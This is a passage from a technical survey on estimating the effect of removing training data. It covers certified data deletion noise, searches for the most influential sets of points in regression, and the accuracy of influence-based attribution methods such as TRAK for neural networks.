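Loose bounds are a practical problem in certified data deletion, where someone asks a company to remove their data and its influence from a trained model. Instead of retraining, the company estimates the retrained parameters and adds random noise. The noise hides the estimate's error, which depends on the deleted data and could reveal information about it.

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) defines the guarantee for deleting any set of up to m points. The probability of any outcome must be within a factor of e^ε of what it would be if the company had retrained the model without them and added the same kind of noise. This must hold for all but a small fraction of possible data sets.

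They use noise b whose probability density is proportional to e^(−C‖b‖). Suppose the estimate lies within a distance E of the retrained parameters. Shifting the noise by E changes its density by a factor of at most e^(CE), so C = ε/E is enough. The average length of the noise is then

d/C = d·E/ε.

The company doesn't know the actual error, so it has to use a bound for E. If the bound is a thousand times too large, so is the noise, even if the estimate is nearly perfect.

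According to Rubinstein and Hopkins, the noise in the deletion method of Sekhari and colleagues (2021) grows like 1/λ³, so halving the penalty λ multiplies the noise by eight. Suppose a company deletes four points from a model with a million training points and 100 parameters, and ε = 1. The older bound of 1,600 would require noise with a length of about 160,000, which would make the model useless. The worst-case rate for the Newton step gives noise with a length of about 4 × 10⁻⁸, far below the parameters' statistical uncertainty of about √(d/n) = 0.01.

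A real certificate could not use this rate directly, because the rate omits constants and assumes Gaussian features. Rubinstein and Hopkins hope their bounds will lead to better deletion methods but do not construct any. Their theorem also excludes penalties with a kink, and for those they refer to the deletion algorithms of Suriyakumar and Wilson (2022).

#### One Newton step or two

Guo and colleagues (2020) and Sekhari and colleagues concluded that one Newton step plus noise is enough for deletion, but their analyses implicitly assume far fewer parameters (d) than data points (n). Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, use ridge regression to show why the standard assumptions in such analyses fail when d is comparable to n. These assumptions require each point's loss to have curvature between two positive constants in every direction.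 To stay below the upper constant, feature vectors must have a length of about 1. But a single point supplies curvature in only one direction. In every other direction, the curvature of its loss comes only from its share of the ridge penalty, which shrinks like 1/n and so eventually falls below the lower constant.

Zou and colleagues avoid these assumptions and let n and d grow at a fixed ratio. They find that one Newton step is not enough to delete even a single point, because the noise required for the guarantee noticeably changes the loss at new points. Two steps are enough for any fixed number of deletions. They also work out how many steps are necessary when the number of deletions grows with n but more slowly than n^(1/3).

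Pandey and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a different guarantee. They show that one step followed by Gaussian noise is enough when the number of deletions grows more slowly than about n^(1/4). This guarantee requires the noisy estimate to be at least as hard to tell from a noisy retrained model as two normal distributions with variance 1 and means ε apart are to tell from each other. Noise with a standard deviation of E/ε in each coordinate achieves this, and its length is about √d·E/ε. For 10,000 parameters, this is a hundred times shorter than the noise Zou and colleagues need for the same E.

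A rough calculation shows why this changes the number of Newton steps needed. In this setting, one Newton step for a single deletion has an error E of about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With feature vectors of length about 1, noise of length L changes a prediction by about L/√d. The noise used by Zou and colleagues therefore changes predictions by about √(d/n)/ε, which stays constant as n grows with d/n fixed. Gaussian noise is shorter and changes them by only about 1/(ε√n). A second Newton step reduces E enough that the effect of the longer noise also shrinks as n grows.

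The two papers therefore differ about the noise but not about the accuracy of the Newton step. Pandey and colleagues argue that their guarantee is the natural one in high dimensions, where many kinds of added noise behave like Gaussian noise. It is also weaker, because some rare outcomes can be far more likely under one model than under the other. A company that has to limit the ratio of the two probabilities for every outcome still needs the second step.

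## Searching for the most influential set

A company that deletes someone's data knows which points to remove, but an economist who worries that a few observations drive a finding has to search for them. The economist can look for the k points whose removal changes the evaluation function f most, or for the fewest points whose removal overturns a conclusion, such as the sign of a coefficient. Solving the first problem for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on also solves the second.

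Trying every set quickly becomes impossible, and there is probably no general shortcut. Huang and colleagues cite a result of Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) that the time needed to find the smallest decisive set in least squares grows like n raised to a power proportional to the number of covariates.

### Sorting by influence

With an additive estimate, the search only requires sorting the points by score and taking the top k. Broderick and colleagues turned this into a robustness check for published research, called the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation (AMIP). It is the sum of the highest positive influences, up to a chosen fraction of the data, often 1 percent.

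The recommended check is to refit the model once without the selected points. The resulting change is a lower bound on the largest possible change, because removing the most influential set of the same size must change the result at least as much. If the refit overturns the conclusion, the finding is fragile, however crude the approximation was. If it does not, removing some other set still might. In the Mexican microcredit trial, removing 15 households turned the insignificant negative effect into a significant gain of 7.03 dollars, with a standard error of 2.55.

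The influence scores also show which findings are likely to be fragile. For a regression coefficient, the square root of the summed squared influences estimates the standard error, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the k highest influences add up to at most √k standard errors. If an estimate is ten standard errors from zero, the linear approximation predicts a change of sign only after at least 100 removals, but 100 households are just 0.6 percent of the microcredit sample.

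More data does not remove this kind of fragility. If n quadruples, the standard error halves, so the same coefficient is twice as many standard errors from zero. The minimum number of removals also quadruples, so it remains the same fraction of the data. Broderick and colleagues show that AMIP's predicted change, for a fixed fraction of the data, generally does not shrink to zero as n grows, even if the model is correct and there are no outliers.

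Sorting fails completely for some evaluation functions f. Hu and colleagues point out that if f is the total training loss or the squared distance the parameters move, its gradient at θ̂ is zero, so every point gets a score of zero.

### Amplification

Influence can also miss the single most important point because it ignores leverage. Hu and colleagues prove that for any two points with different leverages, some choice of labels and test point makes the influence function select the wrong one. In least squares, dividing each point's influence by 1 − h_i gives the exact effect of removing that point alone, so ranking points by this effect finds the most influential set when k = 1. Hu and colleagues call this ranking method leverage-adjusted greedy selection (LAGS). For a linear evaluation function, it selects the same sets as RIF.

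For larger sets, LAGS can fail even though every score is exact. One reason is amplification, in which removing points together has a much larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to two points at (2, 6), two at (1, 5.5) and four at (1, 0). The slope is 35/14 = 2.5, and we want the pair whose removal lowers it most.

| Pair removed | Sum of influences | Sum of exact single effects | Actual fall in slope |
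|---|---|---|---|
| Both (2, 6) | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| One of each | 0.357 | 0.431 | 0.556 |
| Both (1, 5.5) | 0.429 | 0.462 | 0.500 |

Both sums rank the three pairs in the reverse of their true order. The points at (1, 5.5) have larger residuals, so removing one of them alone has more effect. But the points at (2, 6) contribute 8 of the 14 units of curvature, and this has its full effect only when both are removed. Rescaling reduces the difference between the pairs but does not eliminate it.

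### Cancellation

The other reason is cancellation, in which removing another point reduces the total effect, even though removing that point alone would have helped. In Hu and colleagues' examples, all the labels lie exactly on a line except those of two points, and the evaluation function is the prediction at a weighted average of those two points.

A five-point version is small enough to check by hand. The points are at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels of −1 at the left end, −2 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. We fit a line with an intercept and look for the pair whose removal most raises the prediction at x = 2/3, which is −0.733 with all five points.

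| Point | Leverage | Influence | Exact effect of removing it alone | Exact effect once x = 2 has gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −2, label −1 | 0.6 | +0.053 | +0.133 | −0.100 |
| x = −1, label 0 | 0.3 | −0.053 | −0.076 | −0.076 |
| x = 0, label 0 | 0.2 | −0.120 | −0.150 | −0.052 |
| x = 1, label 0 | 0.3 | −0.213 | −0.305 | +0.400 |
| x = 2, label −2 | 0.6 | +0.333 | +0.833 | |

Only the two end points have positive scores, so sorting by either column selects them. LAGS predicts a rise of 0.967 from removing both. The actual rise is 0.733, less than the 0.833 from removing the right end point alone.

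In the full data, the two end points are low and both pull the line down. Once the right end point is removed, the low left point tilts the line upward, which raises the prediction at 2/3. Removing the left point as well therefore lowers the prediction again. The point at x = 1 pulls the line up in the full data and has the worst score there. After the right end point is removed, it pulls the line down instead. It belongs to the best of the ten possible pairs, whose removal raises the prediction by 1.233.

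Hu and colleagues show that LAGS always works if all cross-leverages are zero. If the cross-leverage between the two displaced points is nonzero, LAGS fails for some choice of labels and test point.

### Removing one point at a time

The last column of the table suggests that a better procedure is to remove the point with the largest effect, refit the model, rank the remaining points again, and repeat until k points have been removed. Kuschnig and colleagues (2021) proposed this search for influential sets in linear regression, and Huang and colleagues trace a similar procedure for outliers to a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. Hu and colleagues call it the adaptive greedy algorithm.

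In the five-point example, it removes x = 2 and then x = 1, which is the best pair. Hu and colleagues prove that, in their construction, it finds the best pair under cancellation if that pair contains the most influential single point.

This condition is necessary because the algorithm never puts a point back. In the example with eight points, it first removes a point at (1, 5.5), which lowers the slope by 0.231, compared with 0.200 for a point at (2, 6). It then removes a point at (2, 6), for a total fall of 0.556, while removing the best pair lowers the slope by 0.667. No method that builds the set one point at a time can find both the best single point and the best pair, because the pair does not contain that point.

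A greedy algorithm is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 percent of the best possible value if the objective never decreases as points are added and is submodular, meaning that each point adds less as the set grows. Amplification violates submodularity. For example, the first point at (2, 6) lowers the slope by 0.200, and the second lowers it by a further 0.467. Hu and colleagues show that the second-order estimate is submodular only if no pair of points amplifies each other. With independent, symmetric residuals, the probability of this is at most (1/2)^⌊n/2⌋, so the guarantee practically never applies.

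#### What re-ranking costs

In least squares, re-ranking does not require refitting from scratch. After removing point j, one computes its cross-leverage h_ij with every remaining point i. The new leverages and residuals are then

h_i + h_ij²/(1 − h_j) and r_i + h_ij·r_j/(1 − h_j).

The inner products of the points with H⁻¹∇f can be updated in a similar way. Each removal therefore takes about nd + d² multiplications. In the five-point example, x = 1 and x = 2 have a cross-leverage of 0.4, so removing x = 2 raises the leverage of x = 1 from 0.3 to 0.3 + 0.16/0.4 = 0.7.

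Other models must actually be refitted. Hu and colleagues report that their experiments took under 20 seconds with linear regression and 2 minutes with logistic regression. With a small neural network, searching for sets of up to 50 images for each of 50 test images took about 28 hours, even though they removed five images per step and started each training run from the previous model.

The additional computation improved the selected sets. On concrete-strength data with 8 features and 980 training points, re-ranking by exact effects found sets that were more influential than those found by LAGS at every set size, on average over 50 test points. In logistic regression on 21 features of simulated waveforms, re-ranking by plain influence also did better than sorting by it. The classification tests did not include leverage-corrected scores, so they do not show how much of this gain rescaling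 alone would have provided.

A synthetic test shows where the improvement comes from. The dataset had 1,000 points, including two clusters of 50 identical inputs with labels displaced in opposite directions. The two methods performed about equally for k below 50. Above 50, re-ranking did much better because it measured the remaining points' effects after one whole cluster had been removed.

### Small decisive sets in ordinary data

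Hu and colleagues chose labels and test points to make sorting fail. Huang and colleagues tested whether it also fails on data that could arise naturally, and only considered removing up to about 1 percent of the points. All their tests use least squares and concern whether removing points can change the sign of one coefficient.

A method does not have to find the best set, since an analyst would worry almost as much about three decisive points as about two. A "failure without re-run" means that a small decisive set exists but the method's estimate predicts no change of sign. A "failure with re-run" means that removing the method's chosen points and refitting doesn't change the sign either. The second kind is more serious because an analyst could detect the first with a single refit.

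The table shows which of four methods found a decisive set after refitting. Two methods sort once, by influence or by exact single effects, and the other two re-rank after each removal using one of those scores.

| Data | Decisive points | Sort by influence | Sort by exact effects | Re-rank by influence | Re-rank by exact effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extreme outlier | 1 of 1,001 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
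| Two subpopulations | 10 of 1,010 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Little variation in x | 10 of 1,010 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gene expression in mice | 172 of 65,539 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| House prices and pool area | 3 of 340 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sparrow measurements | 1 of 130 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three data sets are synthetic and the last three are real, although the researchers subsampled the house and sparrow data so that the decisive points made up roughly 1 percent of each.

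#### Single outliers

In the first data set, 1,000 points follow a line with slope −1, and one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) pulls the fitted slope to almost exactly 1. This point's leverage is so close to 1 that its influence is about a billionth of its true effect. Sorting by influence therefore selects an ordinary point, and the slope stays at 0.999. Re-ranking cannot help because only one removal is allowed and the first choice is wrong. Dividing each influence by 1 − h_i finds the outlier and predicts the new slope exactly.

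In the sparrow data, influence selected the decisive bird but underestimated the effect of removing it. It predicted that the coefficient for head length would rise from −0.69 to −0.40, but the coefficient rose to +0.40, as the corrected score predicted. This is a failure without re-run, which can be fixed by refitting the model once without that bird.

#### Small groups

The second data set has 1,000 points near x = 0 with a downward trend and ten points near x = 25 that also trend downward but lie much higher. The slope for all the points is a little over 0.5, and removing the ten changes it to −0.99. Sorting by influence selected eight of the ten and two ordinary points, and predicted a slope of 0.462 after their removal. Sorting by exact effects selected the same mixture and predicted 0.456. The true slope after removal was 0.279.

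Each of the ten points has a leverage of only about 0.1, so rescaling raises its influence by only about a tenth. But together they supply about 95 percent of the curvature in the slope. Statisticians call this masking, because each point hides the effect of the others. Huang and colleagues prove an extreme version for a line through the origin. As two nearby points move away together along a line of slope 1, the sum of their single effects tends to zero, because either one holds the slope near 1 when the other is removed. Removing both still changes the slope to that of the remaining data.

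The gene-expression data show the same failure on a larger scale. The regression relates the activity of two genes across 65,539 observations, most of which are zero for both genes. Removing 172 observations changes the slope from 0.536 to −0.003, and re-ranking found 172 that reverse the sign with either score. The additive methods could remove 656, almost four times as many, but they predicted a slope of 0.451 and their selections lowered it only to 0.355.

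#### Speed and competitors

The comparison also included two methods built specifically for least squares, which solve mathematical programs. NetApprox, from Moitra and Rohatgi, found a decisive set in five of the six cases but missed the sparrow. The other, from Freund and Hopkins, succeeded in only one case, or in four when it started from the solution of an easier problem. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 covariates, running times were:

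| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Sort by influence | 0.03 |
| Sort by exact effects | 0.05 |
| Re-rank by influence | 63 |
| Re-rank by exact effects | 76 |
| NetApprox | 3,590 |

Correcting the scores adds little time to a least-squares search, with or without re-ranking, so there is little reason to use plain influence. Huang and colleagues recommend re-ranking by exact effects and plotting the data. They found no realistic data set on which re-ranking failed, though they constructed artificial ones. Their standard for success is easier to meet than finding the most influential set, so this result is compatible with the failure in the eight-point example.

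### Selecting with pairwise terms

A second-order estimate can account for some amplification without refitting the model. Basu and colleagues use theirs to choose a whole group at once. Let w be a list of n weights that marks the chosen points with ones. For a fixed group size k, their problem is to maximize

c₁·wᵀa + c₂·wᵀBw, with at most k nonzero weights.

The vector a contains each point's influence on f, and the n × n matrix B contains the interactions between pairs of points. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on k/n. Because B is the product of an n × d and a d × n matrix, evaluating the objective takes only about 2·n·d multiplications and doesn't require storing B.

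Choosing the best k points is still a combinatorial problem. Basu and colleagues relax it by limiting the sum of the weights' absolute values instead of the number of nonzero weights. They then use projected gradient descent, which takes a step uphill and moves the weights back to the nearest values that satisfy the limit. The resulting weights can be fractions, so one still has to round them to get a set. Their formulation also doesn't cap each weight at 1, so a solver could put a weight of k on a single point. Hu and colleagues restate the problem with weights of only 0 and 1.

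For the eight-point example, the second-order estimate predicts a fall of 0.544 for both points at (2, 6), 0.490 for both at (1, 5.5), and 0.544 for one of each. It correctly ranks the pair that both sorting methods choose below the other two, but ties the best pair with the second best.

Basu and colleagues tested the selection method on 20,000 synthetic points in four Gaussian clusters with five features, using logistic regression and groups of 10 to 30 percent of the data. The optimized groups had higher second-order influence than groups chosen by sorting first-order influences, especially when the groups were large, and higher than the average of 100 random groups. Since the optimizer maximizes second-order influence, this shows that the relaxation finds good solutions to the problem it was given. They didn't retrain the model without the selected groups, so the experiment doesn't show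 that removing those groups changes the model more than removing the others.

### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, found a way to avoid the approximation when f is the slope on a single variable. The fall in the slope from removing a set T is a ratio,

W(T)/G(T) = Σ_{i∈T} x_i·r_i / (Σ_{i∉T} x_i²),

with the removed points' score on top and the remaining curvature below. Neither greedy nor additive selection handles the ratio correctly, but both of its parts are sums. A set lowers the slope by more than some amount η exactly when W(T) − ηG(T) is positive. Apart from a constant, this expression is the sum of x_i·r_i + η·x_i² over the removed points, so sorting maximizes it.

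The algorithm, which adapts a 1967 method by Dinkelbach, starts with η = 0. It then repeatedly selects the k points with the highest scores and sets η to the actual fall from removing them. In the eight-point example, the first scores are 2 for each point at (2, 6) and 3 for each at (1, 5.5), so the algorithm selects both points at (1, 5.5), for a fall of 0.5. With η = 0.5, the scores become 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5, so it switches to both points at (2, 6), for a fall of 0.667. The next round selects the same pair, which proves that this pair is the best.

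Each round takes time proportional to n, and Konrad and Kuschnig report that a few rounds are usually enough. They handle other covariates by first subtracting what those covariates predict from both x and y. The search is exact if this adjustment stays fixed, but refitting the full regression after removing points would change it. Keeping the adjustment fixed is how the algorithm can be fast despite the hardness result for regressions with many covariates.

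Every data set has a most influential set, so finding one does not prove that something is wrong. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) tests whether the set's effect is larger than random sampling would produce. The test compares this effect with the largest effects in separate blocks of the remaining data, using extreme-value theory to account for the search for a maximum. In heavy-tailed data, sets of fixed size can have very large effects by chance, so the test requires more evidence there. The implementation finds the sets by adaptive greedy selection, so it may understate the largest effects when that method fails.

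### When rescaling is enough

Rescaling improves a search when the decisive points have high leverage individually and interact little, as with a single outlier or several outliers in unrelated directions. It adds almost nothing when a group's leverage is spread across many points. An analyst who does not know in advance which case applies can get a clue from the refit that Broderick and colleagues recommend. In least squares, the rescaled prediction is exact when a single point is removed, so any gap between the prediction and the refit comes from interactions within the selected set.

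For the two subpopulations, the refitted slope was 0.279 instead of the predicted 0.456, and for the genes it was 0.355 instead of 0.451. Neither refit reversed the sign, but the gaps were large enough to justify ranking the points again after each removal. A small gap is less informative, because it does not reflect interactions among points that the sort left out. In the eight-point example, LAGS predicts that removing its chosen pair will lower the slope by 0.462, and the refit gives 0.500, a difference of 0.038. Removing the pair it missed lowers the slope by 0.667.

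## Neural networks

In least squares, one refit without the removed points shows how far an estimate was off. But a neural network trained twice on the same data usually ends up with different parameters, so the result that the estimate should predict is itself uncertain. The conditions behind the Newton step also fail in several ways. One can still compute the corrections for a network, but it is less clear that the estimate's error comes mainly from ignoring the curvature lost with the removed points.

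### Which assumptions fail

A network's training loss is not convex, so leverages need not lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a point contributes 5 units of curvature in some direction and the other points together contribute −2. The total is 3, so the point's leverage h is 5/3, and dividing by 1 − h multiplies its influence by −1.5. The reversed sign is meaningless because removing the point leaves negative curvature, and Newton's method then steps toward a maximum instead of a minimum.

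To avoid this, researchers usually replace the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix F + λI, where F leaves out the network's nonlinearity. For the usual classification and regression losses, F is the Fisher matrix described under computing costs. Each point's term in F has no negative eigenvalues, so the leverages stay between 0 and 1. The damping term λI makes the matrix invertible.

Training also tends to stop before reaching a minimum. The formula (H − H_T)⁻¹g_T relies on the total gradient being zero at the trained parameters. If it isn't, a full Newton step includes some movement that further training on the complete data would have caused anyway.

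Finally, the result of training depends on random choices. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the initial parameters, the order of the data and dropout, which switches off random units. The effect of leaving out data is therefore a difference between two distributions of models, and most tests check how well a method predicts the change in the average.

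### Rescaling a linearized network

There is a natural version of the leverage correction for networks. Let φ_i be the gradient of the network's output for input i with respect to all the parameters, and approximate that output near θ̂ by

f(x_i; θ) ≈ f(x_i; θ̂) + φ_iᵀ(θ − θ̂).

This is a generalized linear model with features φ_i and a fixed offset for each point. Let s_i and b_i again be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The leverage is

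h_i = b_i·φ_iᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹φ_i,

and the estimated change in the output for a test input with gradient φ_new is

s_i·φ_newᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹φ_i / (1 − h_i).

A network with several outputs needs the small matrix described for softmax classifiers in place of 1 − h_i.

Most networks have more parameters than training points. If the gradients φ_i are linearly independent and there is no damping, the linearized model can then fit any single point without affecting its fit to the others. Every leverage is therefore exactly 1, and the correction divides by zero. As a result, the leverages in such networks depend heavily on the damping, or on whatever else limits the number of directions in which the model can move.

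When only the last layer is retrained, the layers below supply fixed features, the loss is convex for the usual choices, and the scores are exactly linear in the last layer's parameters. All the results for logistic and softmax regression therefore apply directly, including the experiments with frozen embeddings. They predict the effect of refitting the last layer without the removed points, but not the effect of also retraining the layers below without them.

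### How damping shrinks the correction

Damping adds curvature that no point takes with it, just as a penalty does. Take a direction in which the data supply 1 unit of curvature and one point supplies half of it. If that point's gradient in this direction is 1, the estimates are:

| Damping λ | Leverage | Influence function | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
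| 9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If λ is a penalty in the training loss, each rescaled value is the correct one-step answer for that penalty. But if λ only stabilizes the calculation and training would converge without it, the correct answer is 2.00 in every row. In that case, rescaling recovers almost nothing under strong damping, because the estimate has already lost most of the effect.

Some damping is realistic for a network whose training stops early. In a direction with curvature σ, K steps of gradient descent with step size η cover only a fraction 1 − (1 − ησ)^K of the distance to the minimum. In very flat directions, stopping early has about the same effect as damping of 1/(ηK).

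A point's leverage is at most c_i/(c_i + λ), where c_i = b_i‖φ_i‖² is the point's own curvature. Damping of 0.01 on the average loss over 60,000 images corresponds to λ = 600 on the summed loss, so a point with c_i = 10 has a leverage of at most about 1.6 percent.

Damping can also make plain influence estimates less accurate. Wang and colleagues split their estimates into components from directions of high and low curvature, and found that the low-curvature components are essential for accuracy. A single point can most easily supply a large share of the curvature in these low-curvature directions. Heavy damping may therefore make leverages look unimportant by removing the directions where they would matter.

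### Direct tests

Basu and colleagues tested their second-order estimate on a network with two hidden layers and sigmoid activations, trained on the MNIST digits. They used damping of 0.01 and removed groups of 10 to 50 percent of the training data. Both the first- and second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. The second-order term raised the correlation only marginally, both for random groups and for groups of similar images.

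Damping and missing curvature would each make the estimates too small, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The gains found in logistic regression did not appear even in a small network.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on leverage. TRAK is a widely used attribution method that starts from the one-step Newton formula for logistic regression. It linearizes the network as above and multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of entries to a few thousand. For a classifier with many classes, TRAK defines the output f as the log-odds of the correct class. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−f)), as in binary logistic regression, so each point has a single leverage.

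The final method leaves out the Newton formula's denominator, 1 − h_i, and the curvature weights b_i inside the inverted matrix. Park and colleagues write that both have little effect on the estimates, but their comparison supports this only for the denominator.

They measured accuracy by the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, one draws random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (here half of the data), and retrains the network on each. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its points' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, averaged over test inputs. On CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of the CIFAR-10 images, the results were:

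| Factors kept | LDS |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.499 |
| Denominator 1 − h_i | 0.499 |
| Curvature weights | 0.403 |
| Both, as in the Newton formula | 0.430 |

The leverage correction made no difference to the final method's score, but raised the score by 0.027 when the weights were present. Leaving out the inverted matrix lowered the score from 0.499 to 0.056, so the full-data curvature matters far more here than how the curvature changes when data is removed.

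However, the LDS is a poor test of these corrections. Like the correlations in the earlier tests, it is unaffected by scale. CIFAR-2 has 10,000 training images, and this comparison used 2,000 projected dimensions. With the weights included and all images used, the average leverage is 2,000/10,000 = 0.2. This would raise a typical score by about 25 percent, but the LDS reflects only the differences in leverage between points. DRIF's second factor has no effect on the LDS, because every subset has the same size. Removing half the data also gives more weight to the interactions that RIF omits.

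Park and colleagues add that including the leverages may help outside classification. They also compared gradients from the whole network with features from the second-to-last layer, which is equivalent to using only the last layer's gradients. Whole-network gradients gave an LDS of 0.516 on CIFAR-2, compared with 0.198 for the features, and 0.589 compared with 0.195 for a language model that judges whether a sentence answers a question. A formula that is accurate for refitting the last layer can therefore be inaccurate for retraining the whole network.

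#### Which of TRAK's approximations costs most

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes TRAK with the denominator and weights restored. The analysis covers the removal of one point and assumes fewer parameters than training points, well-conditioned curvature, and losses that are strongly convex in the model's output. The linearization error can be as large as the effect of removing the point. Using the one-step formula instead of retraining the linearized model adds an error smaller by a factor of about √n.

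The table is for a simulated softmax classifier with three classes and 200 parameters. It gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the absolute effect that removing a training point has on the model's output for that point.

| Calculation | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.111 | 0.607 |
| Retraining the linearized model | 0.180 | 1.088 |
| One-step formula with leverage | 0.180 | 1.086 |
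| The same, projected to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.240 |

Here linearizing makes the effects too large, while projecting to a quarter of the dimensions makes them much too small. The leverage formula is almost exact for the linearized model. Because Tong and colleagues keep the denominator throughout, their results don't measure how much accuracy TRAK loses by dropping it. Linearization also does worse in the simulation than it has to, because a softmax classifier's scores are already linear in its parameters, so the version of the correction that keeps all the scores would not need to linearize the training loss.

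Their real-data test, on CIFAR-10, also used logistic regression, as did all of Rubinstein and Hopkins's RIF tests. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether RIF or DRIF predicts the results of retraining a whole deep network better than the influence function does.

### Errors in the curvature itself

Correcting for the removed point's curvature helps little if the estimate of the full-data curvature is badly wrong. Suppose a direction has 10 units of curvature, 2 of them from the removed point. The influence function divides the gradient by 10 instead of 8, so it misses 20 percent of the effect of removal. If an approximation puts the full-data curvature at 40, the influence function divides by 40 and the rescaled estimate divides by 38, so both capture only about a fifth of the effect.

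In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) measured how such approximations affect attribution. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. For each setting, they drew 100 random subsets containing half the data and trained on each with 50 random seeds, about 5,000 runs in all. They used no damping but ignored directions in which the average loss had curvature below 10⁻⁴.

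They then successively replaced the Hessian with matrices that take less computation. The first is the Gauss–Newton matrix, and the next keeps only one block per layer, ignoring interactions between layers. K-FAC further assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs, which reduces each block to a product of two small matrices. EK-FAC lies between the exact blocks and K-FAC. It uses K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one.

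More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The table shows each replacement's share of the total drop in LDS from the Hessian to K-FAC, in a network with depth 8 and width 16.

| Replacement | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to one block per layer | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | −2% | 30% | 9% |
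| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 24% | 39% |

Early in training, the network's own nonlinearity matters most, but it hardly matters near convergence. The methods also become more similar with longer training. Even the best estimate in these tests used the Hessian of the full data, including the removed half. For random halves, the missing correction is roughly a factor of two for every subset, so the LDS cannot detect it.

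Using one block per layer also causes a problem for rescaling, because a point's computed leverage is then the sum of its leverages in the separate layers, which can exceed 1. For example, if a network has one output and eight layers, each with more parameters than there are training points, then without damping each layer's leverage is usually 1. The sum is then 8, and the correction factor is −1/7. Adding a leverage correction to EK-FAC therefore requires either enough damping to keep the sum below 1 or leverages computed from a matrix that includes interactions between layers.

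Wang and colleagues improve the calculation without such a correction. Their method, ASTRA, starts from the EK-FAC estimate and refines it in repeated steps toward the exact damped Gauss–Newton solution. It uses EK-FAC to adjust the length of each step to the curvature, so it needs hundreds of steps where the standard solver may need thousands. The LDS was about 0.5 in many settings, and averaging over several trained models often raised it to 0.6. On a convolutional network, the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with averaged ASTRA estimates.

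This gain of 0.35 is more than ten times the largest gain from leverage in the TRAK comparison, though the two experiments used different networks and part of the 0.35 may come from averaging. ASTRA's matrix still included the curvature of the removed points, so a method can improve its rankings a great deal without correcting for that curvature.

### The path of training

The formulas in the earlier sections assume the trained model is at a minimum of the loss and ignore how the optimizer got there. Unrolled differentiation instead follows the training steps and calculates how a small change in a training point's weight would have altered each one. This takes too much computation for a long run, so Bae and colleagues (2024) developed an approximation called SOURCE, which divides training into segments and treats the curvature as constant within each. Wang and colleagues also apply their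 solver to SOURCE.

The fourteen-point example shows how this differs from a curvature correction. Start from a slope of zero and take ten steps of gradient descent on the summed loss with a step size of 0.01. The slope reaches 1.555, just short of the best value of 1.6. Now remove some points and again take ten steps from zero:

| Estimated change in slope | Two large points removed | One small point removed |
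|---|---|---|
| Influence function | −0.267 | +0.0185 |
| Newton step, usual formula | −0.668 | +0.0191 |
| Unrolled derivative | −0.349 | +0.0130 |
| Retraining for ten steps | −0.833 | +0.0131 |

For the large pair, the missing curvature causes most of the influence function's error. The Newton step is still inaccurate because training without the two points is slower, so ten steps no longer get close to the new minimum. The unrolled derivative includes this slowdown, but only to first order.

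For the small point, the ranking of the methods is reversed. The unrolled derivative is nearly exact, while the influence function's estimate is too large because it ignores the training path. The curvature correction makes that estimate larger still, though only slightly, because the point's leverage is only 1/30. Correcting for curvature can therefore make an estimate worse when ignoring early stopping has already made it too large.

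In real networks, some directions converge long before others, so both situations can occur in the same model. TRAK's results give a rough idea of how much the stage of training matters. With 100 models on CIFAR-10, its LDS rose from 0.100 for models trained for one epoch to 0.265 for ten epochs and 0.308 for 25. Since this comparison changed only the models used to compute the scores, it doesn't isolate the error that unrolling would correct.

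### Random seeds

Hong and colleagues report that Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in work on "distributional" attribution, traced much of the apparent error in leave-one-out tests to randomness in initialization and training. That work proposes influence estimates and tests that account for this randomness. If randomness alone makes two runs differ by more than the effect of removing a point, comparing them is a poor test of the estimate.

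A leverage correction is hard to detect against this noise. Suppose an output has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds. If removing a group changes the average output by 0.1, a 10 percent correction is 0.01. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.01 takes 200 runs with the group and 200 without it. If removing one point changes the average by 0.001, a 10 percent correction is 0.0001, and reducing the standard error to that size takes two million runs with the point and two million without it.

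Averaging the attribution scores over several models also helps a lot. On CIFAR-2, Park and colleagues report an LDS of 0.096 from one model, 0.203 from five and 0.516 from 100, although other settings differed somewhat. Not all of this gain comes from averaging over seeds, since on CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from only five runs gave 0.329, close to the 0.355 from 100 separate runs. Tong and colleagues show that averaging also reduces noise from random projection, so M models with k projection dimensions each can separate influential points about as well as one model with M·k.

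### Whether convex models are a fair guide

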